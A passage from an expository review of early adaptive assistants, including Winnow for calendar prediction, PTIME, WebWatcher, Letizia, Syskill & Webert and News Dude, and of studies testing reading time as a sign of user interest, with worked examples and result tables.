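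Blum's version consists of many simple predictors called specialists. Each has two conditions, such as "the event is a meeting" and "the attendee is a graduate student". A specialist makes a prediction only when both hold, and it predicts whatever happened most often in the last five such cases. The specialists that apply to a new meeting vote, and each vote counts in proportion to the specialist's weight.

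Every specialist starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm halves a specialist's weight when it is wrong, and multiplies the weight by 1.5 when the specialist is right but the overall vote is wrong. Suppose one specialist with a weight of 1.5 predicts a 30-minute meeting, while two others, with weights of 1 and 0.25, predict 60 minutes. The vote is 1.5 to 1.25, so the program suggests 30 minutes. If the person enters 60, the first weight falls to 0.75 and the others rise to 1.5 and 0.375. The next time the three disagree in this way, 60 minutes wins 1.875 to 0.75.

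The algorithm does not raise a specialist's weight for being right when the vote was also right. Blum found that performance dropped if it did. A specialist's weight therefore measures how much the program should have relied on it when the others were mistaken, rather than its overall accuracy.

Winnow did better than CAP on every prediction for both users:

| Prediction | CAP, user A | Winnow, user A | CAP, user B | Winnow, user B |
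|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 64% | 75% | 33% | 71% |
| Duration | 63% | 71% | 69% | 73% |
| Start time | 34% | 51% | 32% | 58% |
| Day of week | 50% | 57% | 37% | 47% |
| Average | 53% | 63% | 43% | 62% |

The largest difference is in user B's locations, which CAP predicted correctly 33 percent of the time and Winnow 71 percent. A program's low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a person has no settled habits. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Winnow, because users saw CAP's suggestions when they made these entries, and some may have accepted a default they would not have chosen themselves.

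Part of Winnow's advantage came from learning after every meeting instead of overnight. When Blum updated it only at the end of each day, its average accuracy fell to 59 percent for user A and 56 percent for user B, still well above CAP's. Fixing every weight at 1 also lowered Winnow's accuracy, to 52 percent for user A, about the same as CAP's, and 56 percent for user B.

Winnow also handled drift differently. Blum argued that CAP's single shared memory made it likely to forget rare but useful events and yet adapt too slowly to small changes. Each of Winnow's specialists had its own memory of five cases. If the AI seminar moves from Monday to Friday, the specialist for AI seminars switches after three Fridays, because three of its last five cases are then Fridays. In a shared memory covering 11 weeks, Fridays would not outnumber Mondays until the sixth week. If a seminar takes place once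 a year, its specialist still has last year's room on record. CAP kept only its latest 180 examples, so it would have dropped that one many months earlier.

This handles drift better than deleting the oldest case, the MIT agents' main method, but it did not eliminate the problem. Winnow's accuracy in predicting Mitchell's meeting locations also dipped, and the larger dips came roughly at semester boundaries.

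Blum's results with the other method he tested, Weighted-Majority, suggest what changed at those boundaries. In this method, each predictor uses two features of every meeting, such as the number of attendees and the type of seminar. Blum let the program permanently discard predictors that had done badly. If different features had become important each semester, the program might have discarded predictors it later needed, but over a wide range of settings the discarding did almost no harm. It seems that the same features stayed important and the right response to them changed. For example, a seminar's name remained a good guide to its time, even though the time was new.

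Blum also proved a limit on Winnow's mistakes for an idealized case. Suppose that r of the specialists are never wrong, that at least one of these applies to every meeting, and that no more than n specialists apply at once. Then

number of mistakes ≤ 2r × log₁.₅(3n)

CAP used 12 features for location, which form 66 pairs, so n is 66. If ten specialists are infallible, the limit is about 261 mistakes. That is nearly as many meetings as Mitchell had in four months, so the guarantee would be of little use to someone whose habits changed every semester. But the limit grows slowly as features are added. With 34 features there are 561 pairs, more than eight times as many, but the limit rises only to about 366. A designer can therefore give the program many features without knowing which ones matter to a particular person. When Blum did this, Winnow's averages rose slightly, to 65 and 63 percent.

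Winnow could also withhold uncertain suggestions by requiring the leading outcome to receive a large enough share of the total vote. Each specialist divided its vote among the outcomes it had recorded, so one that had recorded three Fridays and two Mondays gave three fifths of its vote to Friday. In predicting the duration of user A's meetings, Winnow was 86 percent accurate when it made suggestions for half of them, compared with about 70 percent for CAP at the same coverage. For user A's days of the week, however, accuracy fell somewhat at the strictest settings, so the most confident suggestions were not the most accurate. Blum could not say exactly why.

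### Why a chosen time may not be a preferred time

All of these gains are in predicting calendar entries. Oh and Smith (2005), in *Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences*, asked how to infer the preference behind an entry. They treated each scheduling decision as noisy evidence of preference and identified two sources of noise. People with full calendars propose times they dislike because the times they prefer are taken, and people defer to those who outrank them.

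Their agent adjusted for both. When a person proposed a time, the agent counted it as a vote for that time, but it reduced the vote according to how full the calendar was:

value of a vote = 1 − (occupied slots ÷ total slots)

If a person proposed 4 o'clock, the agent counted 0.2 of a vote for that time when their calendar was 80 percent full and 0.8 when it was 20 percent full. If the person refused a time that was free, the agent counted a full vote against it. For confirmed meetings, the agent also considered rank, assuming that people reveal their preferences more truthfully when they negotiate with someone junior.

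CAP had no such correction. If a professor met the dean at 8 a.m. every week, CAP would learn to suggest 8 a.m. for meetings with the dean, which would be a correct prediction. Oh and Smith's agent was designed to avoid inferring from those meetings that the professor likes early meetings.

Oh and Smith tested the method on simulated agents in an organization of four. They used the learned preferences to schedule a series of meetings and compared the result with what the true preferences would have produced. The difference in quality was below 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the simulated agents all followed the rule of deference that the method assumed. Real people defer unevenly, and they refuse free times for reasons unrelated to the hour, such as not wanting the meeting.

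### PTIME: asking before watching

A more direct way to find out why people choose certain times is to ask them. Researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California, did this in PTIME, a scheduling assistant within a larger office assistant called CALO. *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) describes a version for meeting requests that can't be fully met. In the paper's example, Alice wants 90 minutes with Bob and Chris on Tuesday afternoon, but they have no such slot in common. Some people would rather shorten the meeting to an hour, while Alice would rather keep the 90 minutes and meet in the morning.

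The researchers first interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers at SRI and had them record a week of scheduling. The participants mentioned much the same considerations, including the urgency of a meeting, their relationship to its host and how often it had already moved, but ranked them quite differently. Some preferences had causes that a calendar would not record, such as when people avoided Friday afternoons because of child care, or late meetings on days when they shared a car.

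PTIME therefore began with optional screens on which people stated their preferences by sorting seven criteria by importance, including the meeting's time, duration and participants, and any changes to existing meetings. PTIME converted the answers into numbers. If some answers contradicted each other, it dropped or relaxed them until the rest were consistent, without telling the person. The researchers thought that consulting people about the contradictions would cause more confusion than it was worth.

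PTIME scored each possible schedule by how well it met the criteria, using this formula:

score = the sum of aᵢ × zᵢ over all criteria + the sum of aᵢⱼ × min(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs of criteria

Here zᵢ is how well the schedule meets criterion i, aᵢ is that criterion's importance, and aᵢⱼ describes how criteria i and j interact. The second sum lets the formula represent people who care about a combination of criteria. Suppose Alice thinks a long meeting is worth little without the right participants. If those are the only two criteria, with importances of 0.3 each and an interaction of 0.4, a schedule that scores 1 on duration and 0.2 on participants gets 0.3 + 0.06 + 0.08, or 0.44. One that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.24, or 0.60. A simple average would rate the two schedules equally. With seven criteria, the formula has 28 numbers to set, far more than most people would want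 to enter by hand.

PTIME then showed the person several schedules, with a short explanation of what each one gave up. It deliberately included some that differed from its favorites, in case its idea of the person's preferences was wrong. When the person chose one, PTIME took this as evidence that they preferred it to the others on the screen, and it learned a second set of numbers from these choices. It combined the two sets as follows:

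final score = α × score from stated preferences + (1 − α) × score from choices

The weight α on stated preferences shrank over time. If a schedule scores 0.8 on the stated preferences and 0.4 on the choices, its final score is 0.76 when α is 0.9 and 0.48 when α is 0.2.

This shortens the cold start, because PTIME has stated preferences to work with before the first meeting. But it also fixes in advance how PTIME handles conflicts between what a person says and what they choose. Someone may say that they want Friday afternoons free and then repeatedly agree to Friday meetings because their colleagues insist. As α shrinks, PTIME gives more weight to the choices, even though the person's wish hasn't changed. That correction is right if the original answer was careless and wrong if the person hoped the assistant would help them protect their Fridays, but the formula treats both cases alike.

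### What the trials of PTIME showed

Berry and colleagues deployed PTIME within CALO and tested it with a small number of users, who were satisfied. The users found its options reasonable from the start and trusted it more over time, and one of the first three schedules it displayed was usually acceptable.

The evidence about users' preferences was much weaker. The preferences people gave PTIME at the outset correlated only weakly with the researchers' approximate measure of their "true" preferences. The trials did not show that a model built from people's answers worked better than one filled with random numbers. In artificial tests with consistent feedback, PTIME learned the right preferences, but the researchers had too little data to show that it did so with real users.

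These results are compatible if most of the options were good enough. When a request leaves plenty of free time, many schedules are acceptable, and a program with random preferences can propose one of them. Berry and colleagues suspected that people may have taken the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best. If so, those choices were also poor training data, because PTIME would treat choosing the first schedule as preferring it to the second and third, when the person might never have compared them.

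So people can be content with an assistant that has learned little about them. That may be enough for a busy person who only wants the meeting arranged. The assistant's limited knowledge matters more if contented users hand over control. Berry and colleagues expected that a user who always found the first option acceptable might eventually let the system decide alone. That user's trust would be based largely on easy requests, but a good model of the person's preferences matters most when every available time requires somebody to give something up.

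## WebWatcher and other browsing assistants

WebWatcher was a web assistant from the Carnegie Mellon group behind CAP. People told WebWatcher what they were looking for each time, and it then recorded which links they followed. Its logs therefore showed both what a person said they wanted and what they did in the same search, which was unusual among the early agents. PTIME, for example, collected people's stated preferences only once, before it began to help.

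In *WebWatcher*, Armstrong, Freitag and colleagues (1995) describe a search for a technical paper. The person starts on a page about machine learning, clicks a link to WebWatcher, and fills in a form with whatever they know about the paper, such as its title or author. WebWatcher returns them to a copy of the original page, with small eye icons marking any links it recommends. They can follow or ignore the advice. The search ends when they click "I found it" or "I give up".

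### The best link and the likely link

Armstrong and colleagues defined two things that WebWatcher might learn about a link:

- *LinkUtility* is the probability that the link lies on a shortest path from the current page to one that satisfies this user's goal.
- *UserChoice?* is the probability that an arbitrary user with that goal will select the link.

People want a browsing guide to know how likely a link is to lead to what they are looking for, which WebWatcher's designers called *LinkUtility*. Armstrong and colleagues instead trained WebWatcher to predict how likely users were to click a link, or *UserChoice?*, because the logs supplied examples automatically. Each time someone clicked, every link on the page became an example, marked as chosen or not. They acknowledged that this predicts only what people tend to select. A link called "Papers" that attracts everyone but never leads to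 the right paper would score high on *UserChoice?* and near zero on *LinkUtility*.

WebWatcher described each link by about 530 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a particular word was present. Of these, 200 covered the text of the link, 200 the sentence around it, 100 the headings above it and about 30 the user's goal. A goal word counted only if it also appeared in the link, sentence or headings. If someone typed "Pazzani", that word could raise the score of a link that mentioned Pazzani, but not of one that mentioned only the University of California at Irvine, where Pazzani worked.

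The researchers tried three ways of learning from earlier searches which features mattered. One was Winnow, which Blum later applied to CAP's calendars. Another compared a link's words with those of links that people had and had not followed. The third, Wordstat, calculated how often people had followed links with each feature, and combined these shares as if they were independent:

score = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

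If people followed 30 percent of the links containing "papers" and 20 percent of those under a heading containing "learning", a link with both features scores 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. But if a word has occurred only once, in a link that someone clicked, its share is 1, so any other link containing it also scores 1. Wordstat's accuracy fell drastically when it gave only its most confident advice, which Armstrong and colleagues attributed to such rare words and to the assumption of independence.

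### Thirty searches from one page

Three people made 30 searches for technical papers, all starting from the same page. The researchers trained each method on 29 of the searches and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested on every search.

The pages had 16 links on average, and a random choice matched the link the person took 6 percent of the time. Winnow's first choice matched it 30 percent of the time, and one of its top three choices matched it 54 percent of the time. When Winnow gave advice only on the 10 percent of pages where it was most confident, its first choice was right 53 percent of the time.

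Random choice is a weak baseline. The same three people started from the same page, so a program could do well by learning which links they usually took, whatever they were looking for. Some of the words that best predicted a click were the names of particular places, such as "uci" and "illinois". Unlike a comparison with random choice, a comparison with a program that always recommends the most popular link would help separate the effect of the goal from that of habit.

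The test also counted clicks in failed searches as right answers. People gave up on 7 of the 30 searches, so if those were about as long as the others, nearly a quarter of the "right" links came from failed searches. A guide that steered people away from those links would have scored worse, even though it might have been more useful.

Armstrong and colleagues left the person in charge of the search, and their figures support that decision. The average search took six steps. If the steps were independent, the chance that Winnow's top three would include the person's link at all six steps is 0.54⁶, or about 2.5 percent. The chance of finding the paper may be higher, because other routes could lead to it, but WebWatcher was far from being able to search alone.

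The group also considered more than the words on the page. In another paper titled *WebWatcher*, Freitag, Joachims and Mitchell (1995) pointed out that existing search tools ignored how pages link to each other and the order in which people visit them. In a third paper of that name, Joachims, Mitchell and colleagues (1995) introduced a method that uses only the pattern of links to find pages related to a given page. This could help when a link's label, such as "my stuff", doesn't describe where it leads.

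By 1997, WebWatcher had given over 5,000 tours of the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. Joachims, Freitag and Mitchell (1997) compare it to a museum guide who knows the visitor's interests, where things are, and how earlier visitors moved through the museum.

### Letizia's rules

Henry Lieberman's Letizia, developed at the MIT Media Lab, did not ask the person for any input. In *Autonomous Interface Agents* (Lieberman, 1997), he argued that typing even one word into a search engine every few steps is too disruptive, whereas a person's actions in the browser give the agent information "for free". Letizia analyzed the pages the person visited and built a profile from words that were common in them but rare elsewhere. While the person read, it searched the pages one link away, then two links away, and showed the promising ones in a separate window.

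The textbook *Modern Information Retrieval* summarizes how Letizia interpreted behavior:

- Bookmarking a page was strong evidence of interest in the terms on it.
- Skipping a link was evidence against the information it led to.
- Following a link could count either way, depending on how long the person stayed on the page and whether they reversed a decision to leave it quickly.

Letizia kept this evidence from one session to the next, so it could make connections that the person had not thought to ask about. Lieberman gives the example of someone who browses pages on French culture, then pages on jazz, and later a calendar of events in Boston. Letizia could then point out a French jazz festival a couple of links away, whereas WebWatcher would have needed the person to ask for it.

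Letizia's rule about skipped links seems the weakest. People skip links because they haven't noticed them, have already read the page, or are in a hurry. On a page with 16 links, one click would count as evidence against the other 15. WebWatcher also learned from skipped links, but only to predict clicks, whereas Letizia treated them as evidence of what people cared about. The rule about followed links is more careful, though it depends on how well reading time reflects interest.

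Lieberman reports no user test, so there is no measure of how well Letizia's profiles matched people's interests or how often they took its suggestions. Lieberman defends the design on the grounds that mistakes do little harm. Choosing a web page is not a critical decision, a suggestion only has to be "better than nothing", and Letizia would soon have another chance. That is a good reason to let an agent make suggestions on weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the suggestions were good. Lieberman also accepts that some people would find a constantly changing window distracting, so even suggestions they ignored could distract them.

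### Twenty rated pages

Syskill & Webert (Pazzani, Muramatsu and Billsus, 1996), from the University of California, Irvine, learned from explicit feedback. People rated web pages as hot, lukewarm or cold, and the program predicted which other pages they would rate hot. It kept a separate profile for each of a person's topics, because the words that help predict interest in a biomedical page are little help with pages about rock bands.

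The program picked the 128 words whose presence or absence in the rated pages best separated hot pages from the rest. It then used a *naive Bayesian classifier* to estimate the probability that the person would like a page, and displayed that probability next to the page's link. The classifier estimates how strongly each word points toward a hot rating and combines the estimates as if the words occurred independently.

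Four people rated pages for six profiles, with between 26 and 154 pages in each. The researchers trained the program on random samples of different sizes from a person's ratings and tested it on the rest. This test measured agreement with people's explicit judgements, whereas WebWatcher's measured agreement with its users' clicks.

After training on 20 rated pages, the Bayesian classifier was right 77 percent of the time, averaged over the six profiles. Pazzani and colleagues chose 20 because they thought most people would want results after rating about that many. Most pages on every topic were not hot, so even a program that always predicted "not interested" would have been right more than half the time. On most topics, the classifier did substantially better than that.

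The benefit of rating more pages depended on the topic. For biomedical pages, the accuracy of all the methods stayed between 68 and 78 percent as the number of rated pages rose to 50, so more ratings helped little. For movies, accuracy varied more, between 55 and 85 percent.

The program could be much more reliable when it was confident. In a separate test on the 127 biomedical pages, the researchers predicted each page from the ratings of all the others:

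| Predicted probability of interest | Pages | Pages the person rated hot |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 21 | 19 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 42 | not reported |
| Below 0.1 | 64 | 1 |

The program was right on 82 of the 85 pages in the top and bottom rows, which is 96 percent accuracy at 67 percent coverage. Its confidence at these extremes was also close to a real probability, while the MIT agents' confidence was only a score. But each prediction drew on 126 rated pages, over six times as many as the researchers expected most people to rate before wanting results.

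Some judgements also depended on things the program could not observe. One person rated bands after listening to excerpts of their songs. Syskill & Webert could only use the text about the bands, from which it could learn that words such as "haunting" or "drums" tended to appear on the pages of bands this person liked.

### Short-term and long-term interests

Billsus and Pazzani next built agents for news, where interests can change within days. Someone may follow a space shuttle mission closely until it lands but remain interested in science for years. CAP had to handle both kinds of change with one memory, and its accuracy fell at the end of each semester.

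*A Hybrid User Model for News Story Classification* (Billsus and Pazzani, 1999) describes News Dude, a prototype for a car radio that read news stories aloud. It kept two models of each listener. The short-term model held the 100 most recently rated stories. It scored a new story by averaging the ratings of similar ones, giving more weight to closer matches, so one rated story about a shuttle mission was enough to score the next report on that mission. The long-term model was a Bayesian classifier that learned from all the listener's ratings, using about 200 recurring words that the researchers had picked by hand.

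The agent tried the short-term model first and used the long-term model only if no recent story was similar enough. If the new story also had too few informative words for the long-term model, the agent gave it a fairly low default score.

As an exception, if a new story was almost identical to one the person had already rated, the agent assumed they knew the news and sharply reduced the score. Data from a later agent supported this, showing that people were more likely to open a story the more it resembled one they had liked, up to a point, after which the likelihood fell. Reading a story can satisfy the interest that led someone to open it, so an agent that offered more of the same would be wrong about what they wanted next.

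Ten people trained News Dude for four to eight days. Its performance improved rapidly over the first three sessions and then fluctuated as the news changed. After three sessions, people rated about 75 percent of its top five recommendations as interesting.

Billsus and Pazzani (2000), in *User Modeling for Adaptive News Access*, tested the split between ratings and behavior on a larger scale with the Daily Learner. Its web version learned from ratings. A version for the Palm VII, a wireless handheld computer, learned only from which stories people opened and how much of each they downloaded. Beyond a monthly allowance, each page of text cost about 10 cents, so opening a story was stronger evidence of interest than an ordinary click.

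In the results below, *precision* is the share of stories the agent classified as interesting that were interesting according to the person's ratings or choices. *Recall* is the share of all the interesting stories that the agent classified as interesting.

| Model | Web precision | Web recall | Palm precision | Palm recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 72% | 56% | 32% | 29% |
| Short-term only | 68% | 45% | 29% | 25% |
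| Long-term only | 67% | 44% | 26% | 23% |

Combining the models mainly helped the agent find more of the interesting stories. It made less difference to the top four recommendations, whose precision on the web was 73.2 percent with both models and 72.5 percent with the short-term model alone.

People rated about 58 percent of the web stories as interesting but opened only 18 percent of the Palm stories, so the web version would have scored higher even by guessing. Its higher scores therefore don't show that ratings taught the agent more than behavior did. Precision in the top four was about 1.3 times the base rate on the web and 1.8 times the base rate on the Palm. These ratios don't show which taught the agent more either, because "interesting" meant a favorable rating on the web and a download on the Palm.

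Billsus and Pazzani also tested whether people accepted the agent's choices. For four weeks, each Palm screen showed two stories chosen by the agent and two in the order set by the news site's editors. The two kinds alternated, and the server decided at random which came first. The 222 users were not told which was which. They opened 13.3 percent of the editors' stories and 19.0 percent of the agent's, a rate 43 percent higher.

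This is stronger evidence than WebWatcher's comparison with random choice, because professional editors had already put the most important news first. The random order also kept screen position from favoring either side. However, the researchers did not ask people whether the stories had been worth opening.

More than 80 percent of the Daily Learner's users reached it through the Palm. Billsus and Pazzani attributed this partly to the Palm version not requiring ratings, although small screens and costly data also made personalization more valuable there.

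### What a typed goal added

WebWatcher users typed what they wanted into a form before their first click. Letizia had to observe a person's browsing for a while before it had a profile, and Syskill & Webert needed the person's ratings. A typed goal can also be unrelated to the person's past. If a biologist is looking for a paper on machine learning for a colleague, a profile of the biologist's interests will lead to the wrong suggestions. Pazzani and colleagues thought the two approaches served different purposes, since a profile can be used to suggest new sources that the person has no specific plan to look for.

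Armstrong and colleagues did not repeat their test of WebWatcher without the goal words, so it is unclear how much the goal improved its predictions. The closest evidence comes from later work on Syskill & Webert. Pazzani and Billsus (1997) let people provide their own profiles, which the program then revised as it received ratings. This predicted people's ratings significantly better than learning from ratings alone. The profiles described lasting interests rather than a goal for one search, but the result makes it likely that people can usefully tell a program things it would otherwise learn slowly.

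The goal also made it possible to judge a search by its outcome rather than by the next click. Users who clicked "I found it" were reporting that the search had succeeded, and WebWatcher had a record of every link that led there. Training only on those searches would have brought it closer to learning which links were useful. Armstrong and colleagues recorded the answers but trained WebWatcher on all 30 searches alike, so a click in a failed search counted as much as one in a successful search.

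## Reading time as a sign of interest

Letizia counted a followed link for or against a topic depending partly on how long the person stayed on the page. Time is attractive as implicit feedback because every visit provides a measurement, even visits to pages that nobody would bother to rate. But a program can measure only *display time*, which is how long a page stays on the screen. That includes any time the person spent doing something other than reading, such as talking on the phone.

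From 1994 onward, several groups of researchers compared reading times with people's own judgements of what they had read. The times matched those judgements closely when people were reading discussion groups for interest, but poorly when researchers followed them through their ordinary work.

### Usenet messages

In *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval* (1994), Morita and Shinoda tested whether readers of Usenet, an early system of public discussion groups on the internet, spent longer on the messages they preferred. Oard and Kim summarize the results in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* (2001). Over six weeks, eight participants' reading times had a strong positive correlation with their ratings. Morita and Shinoda also simulated a filter for new messages. It had better precision and recall when they treated every message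 read for more than 20 seconds as relevant than when they used the messages explicitly rated as relevant.

Konstan, Miller and colleagues (1997) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *GroupLens*. The GroupLens system recommended Usenet articles by *collaborative filtering*, which predicts a person's rating of an item from the ratings of people who have tended to agree with that person. In a seven-week trial in 1996, 250 volunteers used modified news-reading programs that displayed these predictions, and submitted 47,569 ratings on a scale from 1 ("really bad") to 5 ("great").

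The trial also showed why the researchers wanted a substitute for ratings. Rating an article took at most one extra keystroke, but people often didn't bother. In busy groups, they rated as few as 1 or 2 percent of articles. New users received no predictions until they had rated several articles, and many gave up before then. More than half of those who signed up stopped rating actively after a couple of weeks.

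Reading time could fill many of these gaps. Konstan and colleagues found that average reading time rose with the rating, and that predictions based on time were nearly as accurate as those based on ratings. They also confirmed Morita and Shinoda's finding that the relationship did not depend on article length. This mattered because a long article takes longer to read whether or not the reader likes it.

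Konstan and colleagues reported the average reading time for each rating, not how closely time and rating agreed for individual articles. An average can be precise even when a single visit is weak evidence. Suppose people spend an average of 40 seconds on articles they like and 30 seconds on the rest, but individual times typically vary by 30 seconds in either direction. With 10,000 articles of each kind, both averages would be accurate to within a second, so the difference between them would be clear. But a program could infer little from one 40-second visit about whether the person liked the article.

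Usenet was also a good place to use a weak signal, because readers had chosen the groups themselves and were mostly doing one thing, and mistakes did little harm. Konstan and colleagues pointed out that a reader can dismiss an unwanted article in a few seconds, and that a valuable article the reader misses tends to come up again in later discussion. They contrasted this with legal research, where missing an important precedent can have serious consequences.

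A reading-time threshold that works for Usenet messages may not work for other kinds of text. Oard and Kim describe experiments with journal articles in which people typically spent longer on relevant abstracts than earlier studies had reported for relevant Usenet messages. Every document that people printed was relevant, but many had been on the screen only briefly. Someone who prints an article at once probably wants it very much, yet a program that measured only display time would record a lack of interest.

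### The Curious Browser

Claypool, Le and colleagues (2001) extended the comparison to web pages of all kinds in *Implicit Interest Indicators*. They built a browser that recorded time, scrolling, mouse movement and clicks, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 whenever the person left a page. *Curious Browsers*, by Brown and Claypool, describes the experiment in more detail. The researchers installed the browser on about 40 laboratory computers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute for about two weeks. They told people to use it for browsing, without giving them a particular task or explaining the purpose. About 80 people visited some 2,500 pages and rated 80 percent of them.

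| Rating | Share of ratings | Median time on page | Median time scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 13.4 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| 2 | 16% | 18.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| 3 | 27% | 21.2 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| 4 | 23% | 24.4 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| 5 | 22% | 26.8 seconds | 7.4 seconds |

Both times roughly doubled from the lowest rating to the highest. A second paper on this research, *Inferring User Interest* (Claypool, Brown and colleagues, 2001), calls the relationship strong and positive. The number of mouse clicks on a page did not indicate interest, since the median was one or two at every rating.

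However, time on the page differed by less than five seconds between neighboring ratings. A program using Morita and Shinoda's 20-second threshold here would have counted more than half of the pages rated 3 as interesting, and perhaps nearly half of those rated 2 if their times varied widely.

Brown and Claypool estimated that time and scrolling could each predict ratings with about 70 percent accuracy. However, they counted a prediction as false only if it was off by more than 2 points on a five-point scale. A program that guessed 3 for every page would never be off by more than 2, so it would score 100 percent without observing anything. Even if predictions that were off by exactly 2 also counted as false, always guessing 3 would be right for 66 percent of the ratings. The medians are therefore better evidence of a relationship than the accuracy figure.

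The researchers had noticed that people sometimes followed the text with the cursor, so they also traced the mouse's path in a second experiment, with about 80 people and 1,000 pages. Horizontal mouse movements correlated quite well with the ratings, as did the total of horizontal and vertical movements. Time on the page, which had looked like a good indicator in the first experiment, was not statistically significant in the second, although Brown and Claypool thought the plots still suggested a relationship.

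### The same test during a search

Kelly and Belkin (2001), in *Reading Time, Scrolling and Interaction*, tested Morita and Shinoda's result in a different setting. They used logs from an experiment at Rutgers University in which volunteers searched a document collection and had to save documents that covered different aspects of assigned topics. Kelly and Belkin analyzed the first six volunteers, who each made six searches and together opened 561 documents. They treated the 240 saved documents as relevant and the other 321 as not relevant.

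People spent an average of 27.6 seconds on the relevant documents and 25.6 seconds on the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was small compared with the variation between documents, which had a standard deviation of about 25 seconds in both groups. The most common viewing time in both groups was around 10 seconds. Scrolling was no more informative, since people scrolled 4.4 times per relevant document and 4.2 times per other document.

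The volunteers might have left a relevant document unsaved if it only repeated an aspect they had already covered, which would blur the difference between saved and unsaved documents. But Kelly and Belkin thought the main reason might be the task. Morita and Shinoda's readers only had to read and score incoming messages from groups that presumably interested them. The Rutgers volunteers had to write queries, judge documents, and save and label them within a time limit, on topics that someone else had chosen, so they may have rushed through everything.

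### A minute on a story and a minute on a form

The task can reverse the signal as well as weaken it. A person who spends 60 seconds on a news story is probably interested in it, but a person who spends 60 seconds on a short online form may be stuck. Form designers usually try to reduce the time people spend, while publishers are often pleased when it rises.

Suppose someone opens 100 news stories, of which 50 interest them, and 100 short forms, of which 50 are clear and 50 are confusing. The table counts the visits that last about 60 seconds:

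| Kind of page | 60-second visits that went well | 60-second visits that went badly | Share that went well |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 20 (interesting) | 2 (dull) | 91% |
| Forms | 5 (clear) | 20 (confusing) | 20% |
| Both together | 25 | 22 | 53% |

Half of all visits went well, so without reading time a program would estimate a 50 percent chance that a given visit did. If the program uses both reading time and the kind of page, a 60-second visit raises the estimate to 91 percent for a news story and lowers it to 20 percent for a form. If it ignores the kind of page, the same visit moves the estimate only to 53 percent, even though reading time is highly informative for both kinds.

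The program would do even worse if it learned from news stories that longer reading time meant more interest, then applied that rule to forms. If a person spent a minute confused by an insurance form, the program would infer that they were interested in insurance and suggest more pages about it.

### Fourteen weeks of ordinary work

*Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (Kelly and Belkin, 2004) describes a study of how much the task matters outside the laboratory, which followed seven doctoral students for a 14-week semester. The students came from seven fields, including history, geography and electrical engineering. Each received a laptop and printer to use during the study and keep afterwards. Software on the laptop recorded every keystroke, the programs they used and the pages they visited, along with the times. The students knew about the logging but could not control it.

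The students also listed their tasks in their own words and updated these lists every week. One student named only 6 broad tasks, such as dissertation research and shopping, while another named 33, including running a fantasy soccer league and buying a mandolin.

Once a week, each student came to the researcher's office for up to an hour to judge pages from the previous week. The researchers left out pages such as advertisements, search pages and mail, and if more than 150 pages remained, they chose 150 at random. For each page, the student chose the task it belonged to, rated how useful its content was for that task on a seven-point scale, and said how confident they were in that rating. Students rated usefulness for navigation on a separate scale, because people in a pilot study had marked pages as useful just for leading to a good page. Over the semester, the students evaluated between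 193 and 1,181 pages each, and they were generally very confident in their ratings.

The software that logged reading times on the laptops sometimes shut down, so the researchers tried to fill the gaps with times from a proxy server, a separate computer through which the students' web traffic passed. For the 2,776 pages with both measurements, the correlation between them was 0.013, which is practically zero. The researchers therefore used only the laptop times, which covered 58 percent of the pages. Researchers and companies that rely on server records may face the same problem, though another way of calculating the times might have worked better.

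For each of seven students, Kelly and Belkin tested whether average display time differed between pages with different usefulness ratings. It differed for only one student, who kept pages rated 6 or 7 open significantly longer than pages rated 1. Display time differed between tasks for five of the seven. One student kept news pages open significantly longer than shopping pages, and another kept news pages open longer than pages about jobs.

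The students also differed in their general pace. One consistently kept pages open longer than the others, and another consistently moved on sooner. A program that used one reading-time threshold for everybody would classify the slow student as interested in nearly everything and the fast one as interested in very little.

The study doesn't prove that display time was useless for the other six students. They had chosen to open these pages, and their average ratings ran from 4.6 to 6.1 out of 7, so there were relatively few low-rated pages for comparison. Kelly and Belkin also added up the time from repeated visits to the same page within a week, so a page that a student passed through ten times could look like one they had read carefully. They did not claim that seven students represented people in general. But a program working in the background would face the same mixture of tasks and repeat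 visits, and it would not have learned much from simple display time about what these students found useful.

A change of task can also change reading times in a misleading way. A student who finishes a dissertation and starts looking for jobs may spend much less time on each page. A program with a fixed threshold would record a loss of interest, though the student may care about the job pages at least as much as the earlier ones.

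### How pooling creates a correlation

Earlier results could look better than this partly because they combined many people. Suppose that Ann reads quickly and gives low ratings, while Ben reads slowly and gives high ones. Each of them visits four pages:

| Person | Time on page and rating |
|---|---|
| Ann | 4 seconds, rating 2; 4 seconds, rating 4; 6 seconds, rating 2; 6 seconds, rating 4 |
| Ben | 40 seconds, rating 5; 40 seconds, rating 7; 60 seconds, rating 5; 60 seconds, rating 7 |

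Ann's ratings average 3 whether she spends 4 seconds or 6, so her correlation between time and rating is zero. Ben's is zero too, because his ratings average 6 at both 40 and 60 seconds. But the correlation across all eight visits is 0.79, because the long visits and the high ratings are all Ben's.

The general rule uses *covariance*, a measure that is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If each person contributes the same number of visits, then

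pooled covariance = average covariance within each person + covariance between people's averages

In the example, the first term is zero, so the whole correlation comes from the second. The pooled figure helps in guessing whether a visit was Ann's or Ben's, but it doesn't help Ann's assistant work out which of her pages she liked. Pooling can also hide a real relationship. If Ben gave lower ratings than Ann, the second term would be negative and could cancel out a positive relationship within each person.

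The Curious Browser's medians pool about 80 people, so they may partly reflect differences in how long people generally spend reading. The GroupLens predictions were probably less affected, because GroupLens matched readers by the correlation between their scores for the same articles, and that correlation stays the same if one reader takes twice as long over every article.

### One threshold for the task or one for the person

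If both tasks and people differ, a designer could set a different time threshold for each task, each person, or each combination of the two. In *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information*, White and Kelly (2006) compared these options using the logs of the same seven students. They sorted the students' own tasks into nine groups, such as academic research, shopping and travel.

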